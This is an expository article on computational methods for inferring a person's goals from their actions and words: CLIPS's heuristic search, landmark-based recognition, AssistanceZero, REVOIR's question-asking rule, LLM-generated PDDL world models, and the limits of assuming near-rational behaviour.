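C(s, a) is the cost of the action, which CLIPS looks up. V(s′) is the lowest cost of reaching the goal from the new situation s′, and computing it is a planning problem. The plan covers both players, so a situation includes where each of them is, which keys they hold and which doors are still locked. On a map with 100 open squares, two players can stand in 100 × 100 = 10,000 arrangements, and each key at least doubles the number of situations because it may or may not have been picked up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues narrowed the search a little by having the players take turns. If each player has five possible actions, the planner then evaluates five options at a time instead of 25 pairs.

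### Searching ahead in the maze

Some earlier methods for inverse planning calculated the cost of every action in every possible situation, which is hopeless for all but small problems. CLIPS uses real-time heuristic search, which estimates costs only around the current situation and improves the estimates as the person moves. In the maze, it uses a version called Real-Time Adaptive A*. For each hypothesis, the search works as follows:

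1. CLIPS starts with a rough estimate of V, based on the keys and doors needed to reach the gem and the shortest set of links that connects them. The estimate may be too low but is never too high.
2. After each move, CLIPS lists the neighbouring situations, meaning those that the next action could lead to.
3. From each neighbour, it runs an A* search toward the gem. A* always continues from the situation where the cost so far plus the estimated remaining cost is lowest.
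4. The search stops when it reaches the gem or has examined 2^18 (262,144) nodes, each of which is one situation in the search.
5. CLIPS uses the stopping point to improve its estimates of V for the situations that the search passed through.
6. It adds the cost of each action to V for the neighbour that the action leads to, which gives the Q values for the formula.

The fifth step lets one search help the next. Suppose a search from neighbour n runs out of budget at situation f. For each situation i that the search has passed through, the new estimate is

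V(i) = C(n, f) + V(f) − C(n, i)

where C(n, f) is the cost of getting from n to f. If f is 10 units from n and has an estimated 6 units to go, the whole route must cost at least 16, because A* would have followed any route that looked cheaper first. A situation 4 units from n must therefore be at least 12 units from the gem. If the old estimate was 9, CLIPS raises it to 12, and later searches waste less time on routes that only looked cheap.

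In the worst case, every search uses its whole budget. CLIPS has 16 hypotheses in the maze, and a person who can move in four directions or wait has five neighbouring situations:

16 × 5 × 262,144 = 20,971,520

CLIPS could therefore examine about 21 million nodes to interpret one step by one person in a maze with four possible goals. Keys to pick up and doors to unlock would add more neighbours.

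It usually needs far fewer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues removed actions that are irrelevant to a goal, such as picking up a key that opens nothing on the way to the gem. Each ignored key at least halves the number of situations to consider. They also let CLIPS stop a new search as soon as it joins a complete route to the gem that an earlier search found. Tracking someone who keeps following the expected route then takes very little computation. With these savings, CLIPS estimated the costs in close to real time at most steps. The slow steps are probably those where the person does something unexpected and there is no earlier route nearby to join.

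CLIPS also allows for uncertainty about how reliably the person picks the best action. It uses 33 values of β, from 1/8 to 32, which combine with the 16 hypotheses to make 528 cases, but the different values of β don't need separate searches. Q is the cost of the best continuation after an action, which doesn't depend on how careful the person is. β only determines how strongly differences in Q affect the probabilities, so CLIPS can put the same five Q values into the formula 33 times and average the results. The four sets of costs do need separate searches, because they change which route is cheapest.

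The robot must run the planner again to choose its own action. For this second round of planning, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set a smaller limit of 2^16 (65,536) nodes and a time limit of 10 seconds, and ignored any hypothesis with a probability below 2%.

### Why the household needed a shortcut

The same search did not work well in VirtualHome. A large budget made inference time rise unpredictably, while a small one made the Q estimates unstable, and the goal probabilities depend directly on those estimates.

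Small errors matter because the likelihood depends on differences between costs that are often nearly equal. Suppose setting the table has a total cost of 20 units and the person's best action is one unit better than the next best, which makes it about 20 times more probable when β is 3. A 5% error in either total could erase the difference or double it. This can easily happen if the search from one neighbour reaches the goal while the search from another stops early and returns a slightly low estimate.

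A likely reason for the trouble is that household items can go on the table in almost any order. The largest table setting has 16 items, and fetching the forks before the bowls is about as efficient as fetching the bowls first. A* has to examine many of these nearly identical plans before it finds the most efficient one. In the maze, locked doors determine most of the order.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues solved the problem by deriving a formula to replace the search. It gives a lower bound on the remaining cost, based on how many items are still missing and how many movements are needed to get them. If two forks are still in a drawer, for example, someone has to go to the drawer, pick up both forks and bring them to the table. The bound took almost no time to calculate and gave more stable results than the search.

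A bound that is too low can still work because an error that is the same for every action cancels out in the Boltzmann formula. If the bound is three units too low whichever way the person moves, the probabilities are unchanged. The errors therefore matter less for their size than for their consistency across actions, and counting items produces more consistent errors than a search that only sometimes finishes.

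But the bound applies only to fetching things. Cooking would need a different bound, because two dishes may share a pan, the oven can heat while someone chops vegetables, and a cook may have to wash a knife before using it again. Counting the remaining tasks would underestimate the work left by different amounts for different dishes, so the errors would not cancel. The maze planner was specialised too, since its starting estimate and its rule for ignoring actions both use knowledge about keys and doors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that they set up both planners "in a domain-specific manner" for speed and reliability.

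Anyone moving CLIPS to a new domain therefore needs a PDDL description of the objects and actions, and must also find a way to estimate costs that is fast enough to use after every action and accurate enough to rank the alternatives. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hoped to replace the handmade bound with general-purpose estimates from planning research and to use another form of real-time search that might be stable on a small budget.

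### What complexity theory rules out

A general planner that is fast in every domain almost certainly doesn't exist. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete in STRIPS, the early planning language on which PDDL builds. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves them all quickly, and few computer scientists expect to find one. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) note in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* that the problem is PSPACE-complete even when each action has at most two preconditions and two effects.

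These results concern the worst case, so setting a table can still be easy, and people do it without examining millions of alternatives. But the results imply that a planner can only be fast by exploiting some feature of the domain, such as the fact that forks and bowls can be fetched separately.

Inverse planning also requires more than finding a plan that works, because the likelihood depends on how many moves an efficient player would need. For example, anyone can build a tower of lettered blocks by putting every block on the table and then stacking them in order. That plan is easy to find, but its length is a poor guide to how many moves an efficient player would need.

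Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, found a way to use ordinary planners with fewer runs. Instead of evaluating every alternative at every step, they compare two complete plans for each goal. One is the cheapest plan that includes the actions observed so far, and the other is the cheapest plan that does not. The difference in cost is

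Δ(G) = cost(G with the observed actions) − cost(G without them)

and the likelihood of the observed actions O is

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · Δ(G)))

Suppose someone fills a kettle. Making tea takes 6 units with the kettle and 9 without it, because a pan heats water more slowly. Making a sandwich takes 5 units, or 7 if the person also fills the kettle. Δ is therefore −3 for tea and 2 for the sandwich. With β at 1, the likelihoods are 0.95 for tea and 0.12 for the sandwich. If the two goals started out equally probable, tea now has a probability of 0.89.

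This requires two runs of the planner per goal, or 1,248 runs for the 624 table settings with four types of item. A robot that watches someone in real time would have to repeat these runs as new actions arrive. Each run is also a full planning problem, and *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding the observed actions leaves it as hard as planning in general. The original method also assumes that actions have predictable effects and that both the person and the observer know the full starting situation.

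*Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) describes two of the several ways researchers have found to reduce the computation. The first works only for path-finding, and calculates the goal probabilities from a person's current position without looking at the rest of the route. The second searches for all the goals at once, so it doesn't examine the same situations again for each goal. This could in principle help a system like CLIPS, whose 16 hypotheses all involve the same map, although the best route still depends on the gem and the set of costs.

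### Landmarks

A cheaper approach avoids running a planner while the person acts. A landmark is something that has to happen in every plan for a goal. Anyone making tea has to heat water, and anyone making an omelette has to break an egg. Finding every landmark can be as hard as planning, but there are fast approximations, and the program only has to run them once, before the person starts. After that, it can score each goal by counting:

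score(G) = (landmarks of G observed so far) / (all landmarks of G)

If making tea has three landmarks and the person has completed two, tea scores 0.67. With 624 goals, 20 landmarks per goal and 30 observed actions, the program needs at most 374,400 simple comparisons. In the worst case, CLIPS examines more nodes than that in two searches for a single hypothesis from neighbouring situations.

Gusmão and colleagues tested a landmark-based method on four standard planning domains, including block stacking, deliveries and robots at a dock. The problems averaged about 14 possible goals, and the method took around three seconds per problem on an ordinary processor.

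| Share of the person's actions observed | True goal among the top-scoring goals | Average number of top-scoring goals |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 69% | 1.1 |
| 100% | 99% | 1.2 |

GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model, took about 15 seconds per problem and was right 79% of the time even when given every action. The landmark method was weakest at the start, when an assistant's help would be most useful, though some early observations are too ambiguous for any method to do better than guess.

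Earlier comparisons also favoured landmarks. *Landmark-Based Plan Recognition* (2016) reported that the planner-based methods of Ramírez and Geffner took two to ten times as long as its own landmark method and were less accurate in most domains. Although the paper was evaluating a method it introduced, the speed advantage is expected because the method replaces planning with counting landmarks.

The score is not a probability, which is a problem for language-guided inverse planning. *Landmark-Based Plan Recognition* acknowledges that its method has no probabilistic interpretation. CLIPS needs a likelihood for the person's actions because it multiplies that by the likelihood of their words. A program could convert a score of 0.67 into something that looks like a probability, but the conversion would be a guess, and it would determine how much weight the actions get relative to the words.

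Counting landmarks also ignores evidence about what the person chose not to do. In the Block Words example, a planner treats putting a "t" on top of the "p" as evidence against "pink". The landmark score for "pink" stays the same because it can only rise as the person does more, so "pink" falls behind only if the move completes a landmark for another word. Detours, wasted effort and deliberate avoidance of an easier route likewise count against a goal only if they complete a landmark for another one.

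### Learning to predict the goal

Most of the computation can also be done before anyone needs help, by training a neural network on simulated examples. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) did this for a building task in Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. A person sees a plan of a house and starts building it, and the assistant has to help without seeing the plan. The space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and each position has ten possible contents, including air. Laidlaw and colleagues put the number of possible goals at over 10^400, and estimated that earlier work of this kind had handled fewer than 20 goals.

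The task is an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share a goal that only the person knows. CLIPS addresses a version of the same problem. AssistanceZero never lists the possible houses, however, and never runs a planner to ask how someone building each house would behave. It has a neural network that takes in the history of the game and produces four outputs:

- a probability for each action the assistant could take
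- an estimate of how well the rest of the game will go
- a prediction of the person's next action
- a prediction of what belongs at each position in the finished house

A tree search uses these outputs to look ahead, as in AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned to play chess and Go. In those games, the program is given the rules, and the board shows who is winning. Here, the result of a move also depends on what the person does next and on a goal that the assistant can't see, so the search uses the network's predictions of both.

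The fourth output makes 10^400 goals manageable. The network gives ten probabilities for each of the 1,100 positions, or 11,000 numbers in all, instead of a probability for every house. A correct block earns one point and an unwanted one loses a point, so if the network gives stone a probability of 0.8 at some position and air 0.2, placing a stone there has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

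This works well partly because the score for a house is the sum of the scores for its blocks. The separate predictions lose information about which blocks go together. For example, they are the same for a house that is equally likely to be all stone or all wood as for a house where a separate coin toss decides each block. In the building game, the immediate reward for placing a block is the same in both cases, and the network can revise its predictions for the other positions once it sees what the person does. In cooking, whether to add sugar depends on whether the dish is a cake or a stew, so a list of independent ingredient probabilities would be much less useful.

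Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that learns to act without separately predicting the goal. Their best PPO version built only 7% of the house. AssistanceZero built 27% and reduced the simulated person's actions from 200 to 158. Once trained, it did just as well without any tree search, so the assistant can choose an action with a single pass through the network, whereas CLIPS may need millions of search nodes. The computation happens instead during training, which took about eight million simulated time steps.

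For their main comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues used a more realistic simulated person that combined search with imitation of recorded human play. They also recruited 16 people to build a house alone, with an expert human assistant, and with each of two AI assistants. One AI assistant was AssistanceZero, and the other was a network trained to imitate people, first as builders and then as assistants. All the houses were new to both AI assistants.

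| Assistant | Share of the house built by the assistant (simulated person) | Simulated person's actions | People's rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 | – |
| Imitation | 2.9% | 241 | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 | 3.1 |
| Human expert | no test | no test | 4.0 |

The 16 participants also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than they did alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections, often removing the other misplaced blocks after someone broke one or two. These results are stronger evidence of helpfulness than those for CLIPS, which were measured only with simulated users.

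AssistanceZero shows that an assistant can infer goals from an enormous set, but under conditions that are hard to reproduce elsewhere. Training required a large collection of example houses and a purpose-built simulator about 100 times faster than Minecraft. The test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the results don't show how well the assistant would help someone build something else, such as a bridge. CLIPS, by contrast, can work on a new maze without any training, as long as it has a description of the maze.

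AssistanceZero also doesn't use language. The players can see each other's actions but can't send messages such as "Make the roof flat." Laidlaw and colleagues outlined a version for language models in which messages would count as actions and written tasks would replace the house plans, but left it for future work.

Two papers from 2026 take up parts of that idea. *MindZero* (2026) trains a model to propose and update goals at every step, without a list to choose from. Its assistance test is small: the helper watches someone in a gridworld who wants to put together two blocks of particular colours. REVOIR, described below, plays an assistance game entirely in natural language, but it does not infer goals from a person's physical actions. No published system yet seems to combine language with goal inference from actions at close to the scale of AssistanceZero.

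### Deciding whether to ask

An assistant has to infer the goal and also decide what to do while it is still unsure. Sometimes the best choice is to ask a question. The robot in CLIPS can't do this because it has no way of speaking. Adding a question to its list of actions wouldn't be enough, because of how CLIPS compares actions.

CLIPS picks the action with the lowest expected cost, but it computes each Q-value in that average as if the team will know the goal from the next step onward. This shortcut, known as the Q_MDP approximation, makes the calculation much easier, but it assigns no value to gathering information about the goal.

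Suppose the robot has to open one of two doors, each equally likely to be the right one. Reaching the goal costs 10 units if the robot opens the right door first and 20 if it opens the wrong one first. Waiting costs 0.6, as in the maze, and asking a question costs 1.

| Action | Cost according to Q_MDP | What actually happens |
|---|---|---|
| Open a door | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15 | costs 15 on average |
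| Ask | 1 + 10 = 11 | costs 11, because the robot learns which door to open |
| Wait | 0.6 + 10 = 10.6 | the robot may be just as unsure afterwards |

Q_MDP treats waiting and asking as if both would reveal the goal, so it would ask only if asking had a smaller penalty than doing nothing. Instead, the robot waits, and if the person is also waiting for the robot, it makes the same choice again at the next step.

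Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed fixing this with belief-space planning, in which the robot plans over its own future uncertainty. The robot would consider each action it could take, each way the person might respond, and how each response would change the posterior. If the robot and the person each have five options, there are 25 outcomes after one round and 25³ = 15,625 after three. Computing the posterior for each outcome requires another update over all 16 hypotheses. At the worst-case rate of 21 million nodes per update, the third round alone would require about 330 billion nodes.

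Efficient algorithms also face theoretical limits. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which a person and an assistant interact many times and both learn, with the assistant seeing only what the person does. They found efficient algorithms that eventually achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward that the best pair of strategies would have achieved. They also proved that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. This is another worst-case result, so an assistant may do much better in a particular kitchen.

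REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning) makes the problem manageable by looking only one question ahead. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Zhi-Xuan is one of the authors. A language model proposes a few things the user might want and scores how well each one fits the conversation. REVOIR then imagines asking a question, simulates the answer that each kind of user would give, updates its beliefs and estimates how good its best action would be. It asks if

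expected reward after the answer − cost of asking and answering > expected reward of acting now

In the two-door example, asking saves four units on average, so REVOIR would ask. If both doors led to the goal at the same cost, REVOIR would open one without asking, however uncertain the person's goal was. BALI's rule depends only on uncertainty, so BALI could ask in both cases.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ADAPT, a text-based household simulation with over 230 objects, in which an assistant prepares meals for users with unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. Without examples from other users, REVOIR satisfied about 50% of new users' preferences, almost the same as an assistant that always asked, but it asked about one-eleventh as many questions. With examples, it reached 56%, compared with about 44% for a model given extra training in when to ask. In a separate test on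 ambiguous factual questions, methods that asked questions to reduce uncertainty gave answers of nearly the same quality as REVOIR's, but with one of the language models they needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

REVOIR also takes into account that a user may correct a mistake without being asked. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allowed corrections in the factual test, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications overall (questions plus corrections), while the other methods needed more. Language models played the users in all of these tests, so it's unclear how well the simulated answers match what real people would say.

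A planner that looks one question ahead will assign no value to a question that is useful only because it leads to a better second one. In the household test, REVOIR also had to ask all its questions before starting work, and the user left every physical task to the assistant. If someone began laying the table while REVOIR was deciding what to ask, REVOIR would have no way to learn from what they put out.

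## Building the symbolic model of the world

Someone has to describe the world before a planner can search it. CLIPS uses a PDDL description made up of a domain file, which contains the rules that stay the same across problems, and a problem file, which contains the details of a single problem, such as where the keys are.

### What a description contains

The domain file starts with the types of object, such as keys, doors and agents. Next come the predicates, which are statements that can be true or false of those objects, such as "this door is locked". Each action then has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can perform it, and effects, which are the changes it makes. A simplified action for unlocking a door in the maze might look like this:

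```
(:action unlock
  :parameters (?a - agent ?k - key ?d - door)
  :precondition (and (has ?a ?k) (next-to ?a ?d)
                     (locked ?d) (same-colour ?k ?d))
  :effect (and (not (locked ?d)) (not (has ?a ?k))))
```

The names with question marks are variables, so this one rule covers every agent, key and door. The agent must have the key and be next to the door, the door must be locked, and the colours must match. Afterwards the door is unlocked and the agent no longer has the key.

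The problem file lists the objects and the predicates that are true at the start. For ordinary planning it also states the goal, but inverse planning needs a list of possible goals instead. The program must translate everything the person does into the same terms. If a camera records someone unlocking a door, the planner needs something like `(unlock person key2 door3)`.

The manual *PDDL* describes the language as "intended to express only the physics of a domain". Advice on how to search and any information about the person have to come from somewhere else.

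### What people wrote for CLIPS

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had to write or choose all of the following by hand:

- a domain file for the maze and another for the household
- the starting situations, actions and utterances for 55 problems
- the lists of possible goals
- the costs of each action, including four alternative sets for the maze
- the planner's shortcuts, such as the formula for counting missing household items
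- which actions people were likely to mention, with 18 examples of how they might phrase commands in the maze and 12 in the household

These choices were specific, down to the cost of each action. In all four sets of action costs for the maze, picking up a key has a cost of five units for the person and one for the robot. In two of the sets, unlocking a door also has a cost of five units for the robot. Someone moving CLIPS to a workshop or a hospital ward would have to set the cost of every action there too.

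PDDL descriptions are unusually easy to write for gridworlds. A player is always in exactly one square, so it is clear when one action ends and the next begins. The right key always opens the door. Both players can see the whole map, so the robot doesn't have to infer whether the person knows where a key is. In a kitchen, a hand moving toward a shelf could be reaching for any of several jars, a lid may be stuck, and someone may open the fridge and find no milk. A more elaborate model could include all of this, but each addition gives the planner more possibilities to consider.

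The method also usually assumes that the person and the observer agree about how the world works. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021), which extends the 2020 goal-inference algorithm to people who make mistakes, states that the person and the observer share one PDDL model. This assumption is reasonable in a game where everyone knows the rules.

### Having a language model write the description

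Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, replaced much of this work with a language model. Their system, LIRAS (Language-Informed Rational Agent Synthesis), receives written instructions, a short animation and a question about the person in it. It then works in four steps:

1. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a lightweight Google model that handles text and images, turns the instructions into a PDDL domain file.
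2. The same model writes a description of the person, including their possible goals, what each action might cost them, and whether they can see the whole scene.
3. It labels the contents of each square in each frame. A program then finds the action that best explains the change from one frame to the next.
4. An inverse planner goes through every combination of goals, rewards, costs and beliefs, and computes the posterior from the person's actions.

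In these steps, the language model only builds the symbolic model, and a separate Bayesian program infers what the person wants.

Ying and colleagues tested LIRAS on 235 scenes. In 78 of them, a student who can't see every food truck walks around a campus looking for lunch, and LIRAS has to infer what the student believes and prefers. In another 47, an astronaut crosses different kinds of terrain to reach a space station and may pick up packages on the way. LIRAS has to estimate how hard each terrain is to cross and how much the astronaut values each package. The other 110 scenes come from Doors, Keys & Gems. Some of these have new rules, such as doors that need two keys, keys that can be reused, or keys that open only doors of a different colour.

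Ying and colleagues compared the answers with human judgments because no correct probability exists to check them against. The food-truck and astronaut judgments came from earlier studies. For the mazes, they recruited 100 people, 20 for each version, who rated each gem from 0 to 100. They excluded 13 people who had rated every gem as likely.

The table gives each method's correlation with the average human judgment. "No inference engine" means Gemini 2.0 Flash still wrote the symbolic model but then answered the question itself. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, received the instructions and images without a symbolic model. The last column gives the correlation between the judgments of two halves of the participants.

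| Judgment | LIRAS | No inference engine | o3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.52 | – |
| Food trucks: preferences | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.45 | – |
| Astronaut: rewards | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.33 | – |
| Astronaut: costs | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.80 | – |
| Maze, ordinary rules | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Maze, two keys per door | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Maze, reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
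| Maze, different-coloured keys | 0.74 | −0.11 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Maze, two players | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

LIRAS averaged 0.77 across the nine measures and o3 averaged 0.63. Most of the difference comes from the food trucks and the astronaut's rewards. The two were close in the mazes, except with reusable keys. o3 scored slightly higher on three of the nine measures.

In one maze, making the keys reusable changed how people and LIRAS judged the player's goal. The player walks up a few squares and turns right, passing some blue keys on the left. With single-use keys, people and LIRAS rated gem B the most likely goal, because a player who wanted any other gem would have taken a nearer key. With reusable keys, a single key on the right could open both doors on the way to gem A, so people and LIRAS rated A and B about equally likely. The other models still rated B more likely.

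The inference engine clearly helped Gemini 2.0 Flash, which averaged only 0.24 when it had the symbolic model but no engine. It is less clear that a stronger language model would need one, because o3 did fairly well from the images alone and Ying and colleagues didn't test it with the symbolic model. The comparison dates from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about newer models.

### What LIRAS still needed from people

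LIRAS's prompt for writing the domain file already explains how a gridworld works. It includes a complete example with grid coordinates, rules for moving between squares, and a definition of being next to something. It also explains how two players take turns. For each test scene, Ying and colleagues added the size of the grid and a list of permitted actions. The instructions had to state rules that people would take for granted, such as that the student can't walk through buildings.

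They divided the images into squares because vision models were unreliable at reading a whole scene, but a kitchen can't be divided into squares that each contain one or two recognisable objects. They also tried AutoToM, which works only from text, but the vision models' descriptions of the animations were too inaccurate for it to use. *Simulation to Rules* (2025) likewise notes that vision-language models make mistakes when counting rows and columns.

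When the generated code failed, LIRAS regenerated it until it ran from start to finish. This catches a missing bracket or an undefined predicate, but not a rule that is valid PDDL and describes the world incorrectly.

LIRAS uses language only to describe the scene. The people in the animations don't speak, and LIRAS doesn't calculate the probability of utterances. It automates a part of CLIPS that people wrote by hand, but leaves out the speaker model. It still goes through every combination of hypotheses, so the number of combinations would grow in a larger domain as it does in CLIPS.

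### Writing much larger descriptions

Newer language models can write far longer PDDL descriptions than these scenes need. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (Jiang, Huang et al., 2026) tested three models on block-stacking problems with 5 to 100 blocks. None got more than 20% right with 30 blocks when the models wrote the plans themselves. When the models only had to turn the description into a problem file for a planner, Gemini 3 Flash got every problem right, even with 100 blocks. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a weaker model, fell to 30% with 100 blocks but returned to 100% when it translated one sentence at a time.

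Describing a planning problem is easier than solving it because the search space grows much faster than the description. With n blocks, there are about n² possible facts of the form "block x is on block y", or 10,000 for 100 blocks. The language model has to write down only the facts that are true, but the planner has to search combinations of facts, and the number of combinations grows as 2^(n²).

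Models had more trouble when a short sentence stood for a long PDDL description, as in "all the even-numbered blocks are in one stack". Even the best models sometimes lost more than half their accuracy. Jiang and colleagues largely solved this by having the model write a short Python program that generates the PDDL. Their best models then stayed accurate at every problem size in the main tests. A household robot would need something similar for a request like "Set all thirty places the same way."

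These results cover only the problem file. Jiang and colleagues gave the models a correct domain file, so they never had to work out what the actions do. *Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?* (2025) also supplies the domain file and has models read the starting situation from images. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (Huang and Zhang, 2025) asked models for complete PDDL descriptions. Most of the larger models could write them, but they did worse as the wording of the input became more natural and closer to how a person in a kitchen would talk.

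The planner also timed out on the larger problems, so Jiang and colleagues checked the generated files against correct ones instead of solving the problems. Inverse planning would have to solve such problems many times.

### Learning the rules from experience

A robot in an unfamiliar house may have to learn the rules by observation, often without seeing everything that matters. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) introduced Pinductor for this kind of problem. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) models a world in which the agent sees only part of the current situation.

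Pinductor starts with a description of the task, ten recorded attempts, and a list of the kinds of information that make up a situation, such as the agent's position and what it is carrying. A language model writes programs for how situations begin, how actions change them, what the agent will see, and what reward it will get. Pinductor then simulates many possible hidden situations and compares the predicted observations with the real ones. The likelihood of a real observation is

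P(observation | situation, action) ∝ exp(−d / κ)

where d is the distance between the predicted and real observations, and κ controls how severely the score penalises a mismatch. With κ at 1, a prediction at a distance of 0.2 scores about six times higher than one at a distance of 2. The language model receives the scores and examples of failed predictions, and revises its programs.

Pinductor worked well in several small gridworlds. After three practice episodes, it performed about as well as a similar system that could see the hidden state during learning. Revising the model was essential in a gridworld with lava, where the full method won 83% of episodes, compared with 8% when the model was written in a single attempt.

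It did less well in a block-stacking task, where it won 60% of episodes, while the system with access to hidden information won them all. Six and colleagues traced part of the gap to a single rule about what happens when the gripper reaches the end of the row. The ten recordings weren't enough to determine this rule, and further practice didn't reliably correct the mistake. When the researchers sent the same request for a block-stacking model 50 times, only 36% of the replies were exactly right.

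Neither project infers another person's goal. In the block problems from Jiang and colleagues, the description states the goal, and Pinductor uses its model to plan its own actions. A developer could connect either one to an inverse planner, but recent work on goal recognition tends to start with the rules already written. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) starts from a specified PDDL domain, and Gusmão and colleagues also supplied the starting situation and the candidate goals. No published system seems to write its own model of the world and then infer goals from both actions and speech, though LIRAS comes closest.

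### What a wrong precondition does

A small mistake in the rules can change which goal seems likely. Suppose a person is at a fork in a maze. The left corridor leads to a blue key, and the right one leads to a red key further away. The person wants either a yellow gem behind a red door or a green gem in the open, equally easy to reach from both sides. The person goes right.

Suppose the language model left out the `same-colour` precondition, so the planner treats any key as able to open any door. The costs in this example are invented, β is 1, and the two gems start out equally probable.

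| | Correct rules | Colour precondition missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the yellow gem, going right | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of the yellow gem, going left | 12 | 8 |
| Likelihood of going right for the yellow gem | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Likelihood of going right for the green gem | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Posterior of the yellow gem | 0.64 | 0.19 |

With the correct rules, going right is evidence for the yellow gem because that gem requires the red key. If the rules omit this precondition, the planner predicts that anyone who wants the yellow gem will take the nearer blue key, so going right becomes evidence against the yellow gem. If β is 3, the yellow gem's probability falls to about 0.005. A higher β means the modeled person chooses the best action more reliably, which makes an error in the rules distort the result more.

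An unnecessary precondition can rule out actions that people actually take. If the rules say that opening a fridge requires two free hands, and someone opens it while holding a bowl, the action is impossible under the model. Its likelihood is zero under every goal, so the total is zero and the posterior is undefined. This failure is easy to notice. A missing precondition is harder to notice because it makes too many things possible, so nothing the person does directly contradicts the model.

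Automatic repair faces the same imbalance between examples of success and failure. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) has language models fix a faulty domain file by adding or removing one precondition or effect. In one version, the models also receive plans that should work and plans that should fail at a particular step. A robot watching someone cook would see many plans that work but few of the failures that reveal a missing precondition, because people rarely try actions they know will fail.

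The program could instead keep several versions of each uncertain rule. Five such rules with two versions each would make 2⁵ = 32 domain files, and the 16 hypotheses in the maze would become 512. LIRAS used one model per scene. Ying and colleagues found that the versions that ran differed very little, probably because the instructions already stated the rules.

Even a perfect description of the world can mislead the robot if the person believes something different. In the maze above, someone who mistakenly thinks the blue key opens the red door will go left to get the yellow gem. A robot with the correct rules would then give the yellow gem a probability of only 0.19. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) developed a way to infer what people believe about the effects of their actions and used those beliefs to infer their goals. They tested it in simulations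 and with 12 participants.

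## Assuming that people act almost rationally

A planner computes what an efficient person would do, but real people forget things, take detours and do tasks in their usual order. CLIPS allows for this through its Boltzmann policy, where β sets how reliably the person picks the best action.

### What β can absorb

Suppose someone making tea can take a mug from the left shelf or the right one, and the left shelf is closer. With only two actions, the Boltzmann policy reduces to

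P(cheaper action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · d))

where d is the difference in cost between them.

| β | d = 1 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.125 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.998 |

When β is 0, the person chooses at random. As β rises, they come closer to always choosing the better action, and large mistakes become rare sooner than small ones.

Fixing β at a high value is risky. With β at 3, a slip that wastes two units has a probability of about 0.0025. If the same move would be better for a rival goal by the same margin, a single slip favours the rival by about 400 to 1. CLIPS, by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, avoids this by using many values of β and revising their weights after each action, separately for each hypothesis. If β could be either 0.125 or 3, with equal probability, the slip would favour the rival by only about 3.5 to 1. Under the true goal, nearly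 all the weight would then move to the lower β, so CLIPS would assign a higher probability to further slips by this person under that goal.

This works for random slips. For a given β, CLIPS assumes that each mistake is independent of the others and depends only on what it costs, and many human errors don't fit that description:

- A cook who always gets out the chopping board first can look like someone making a salad.
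- A cook who wrongly believes the milk is in the fridge will walk away from the milk.
- A cook who forgets the salt looks like someone making a dish without salt.
- A cook who switches from soup to salad leaves behind a trail of evidence for soup, and each hypothesis in CLIPS has one goal for the whole task.

Averaging over β doesn't solve this. If the person in the example makes the same two-unit mistake ten times in a row out of habit, the rival goal still ends up ahead by more than 3,000 to 1 with both values of β available. Because the model treats each mistake as a separate accident, a careless person pursuing the true goal is much less likely to make all ten moves than a careful person pursuing the rival goal.

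### Why habits do more damage than slips

A much weaker habit can still mislead the robot if the task is long enough. Suppose two goals start equally probable, and a habit makes each action 1.5 times as likely under the wrong goal as under the right one.

| Actions observed | Odds in favour of the wrong goal | Probability of the wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 7.6 to 1 | 0.88 |
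| 10 | 58 to 1 | 0.98 |
| 23 | about 11,000 to 1 | 0.9999 |

Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel out. If each action favoured one goal or the other by a factor of 1.5 at random, the odds would typically take about a hundred actions to shift as far as the habit shifts them in ten. In that time, a person's actions would normally provide plenty of real evidence about their goal.

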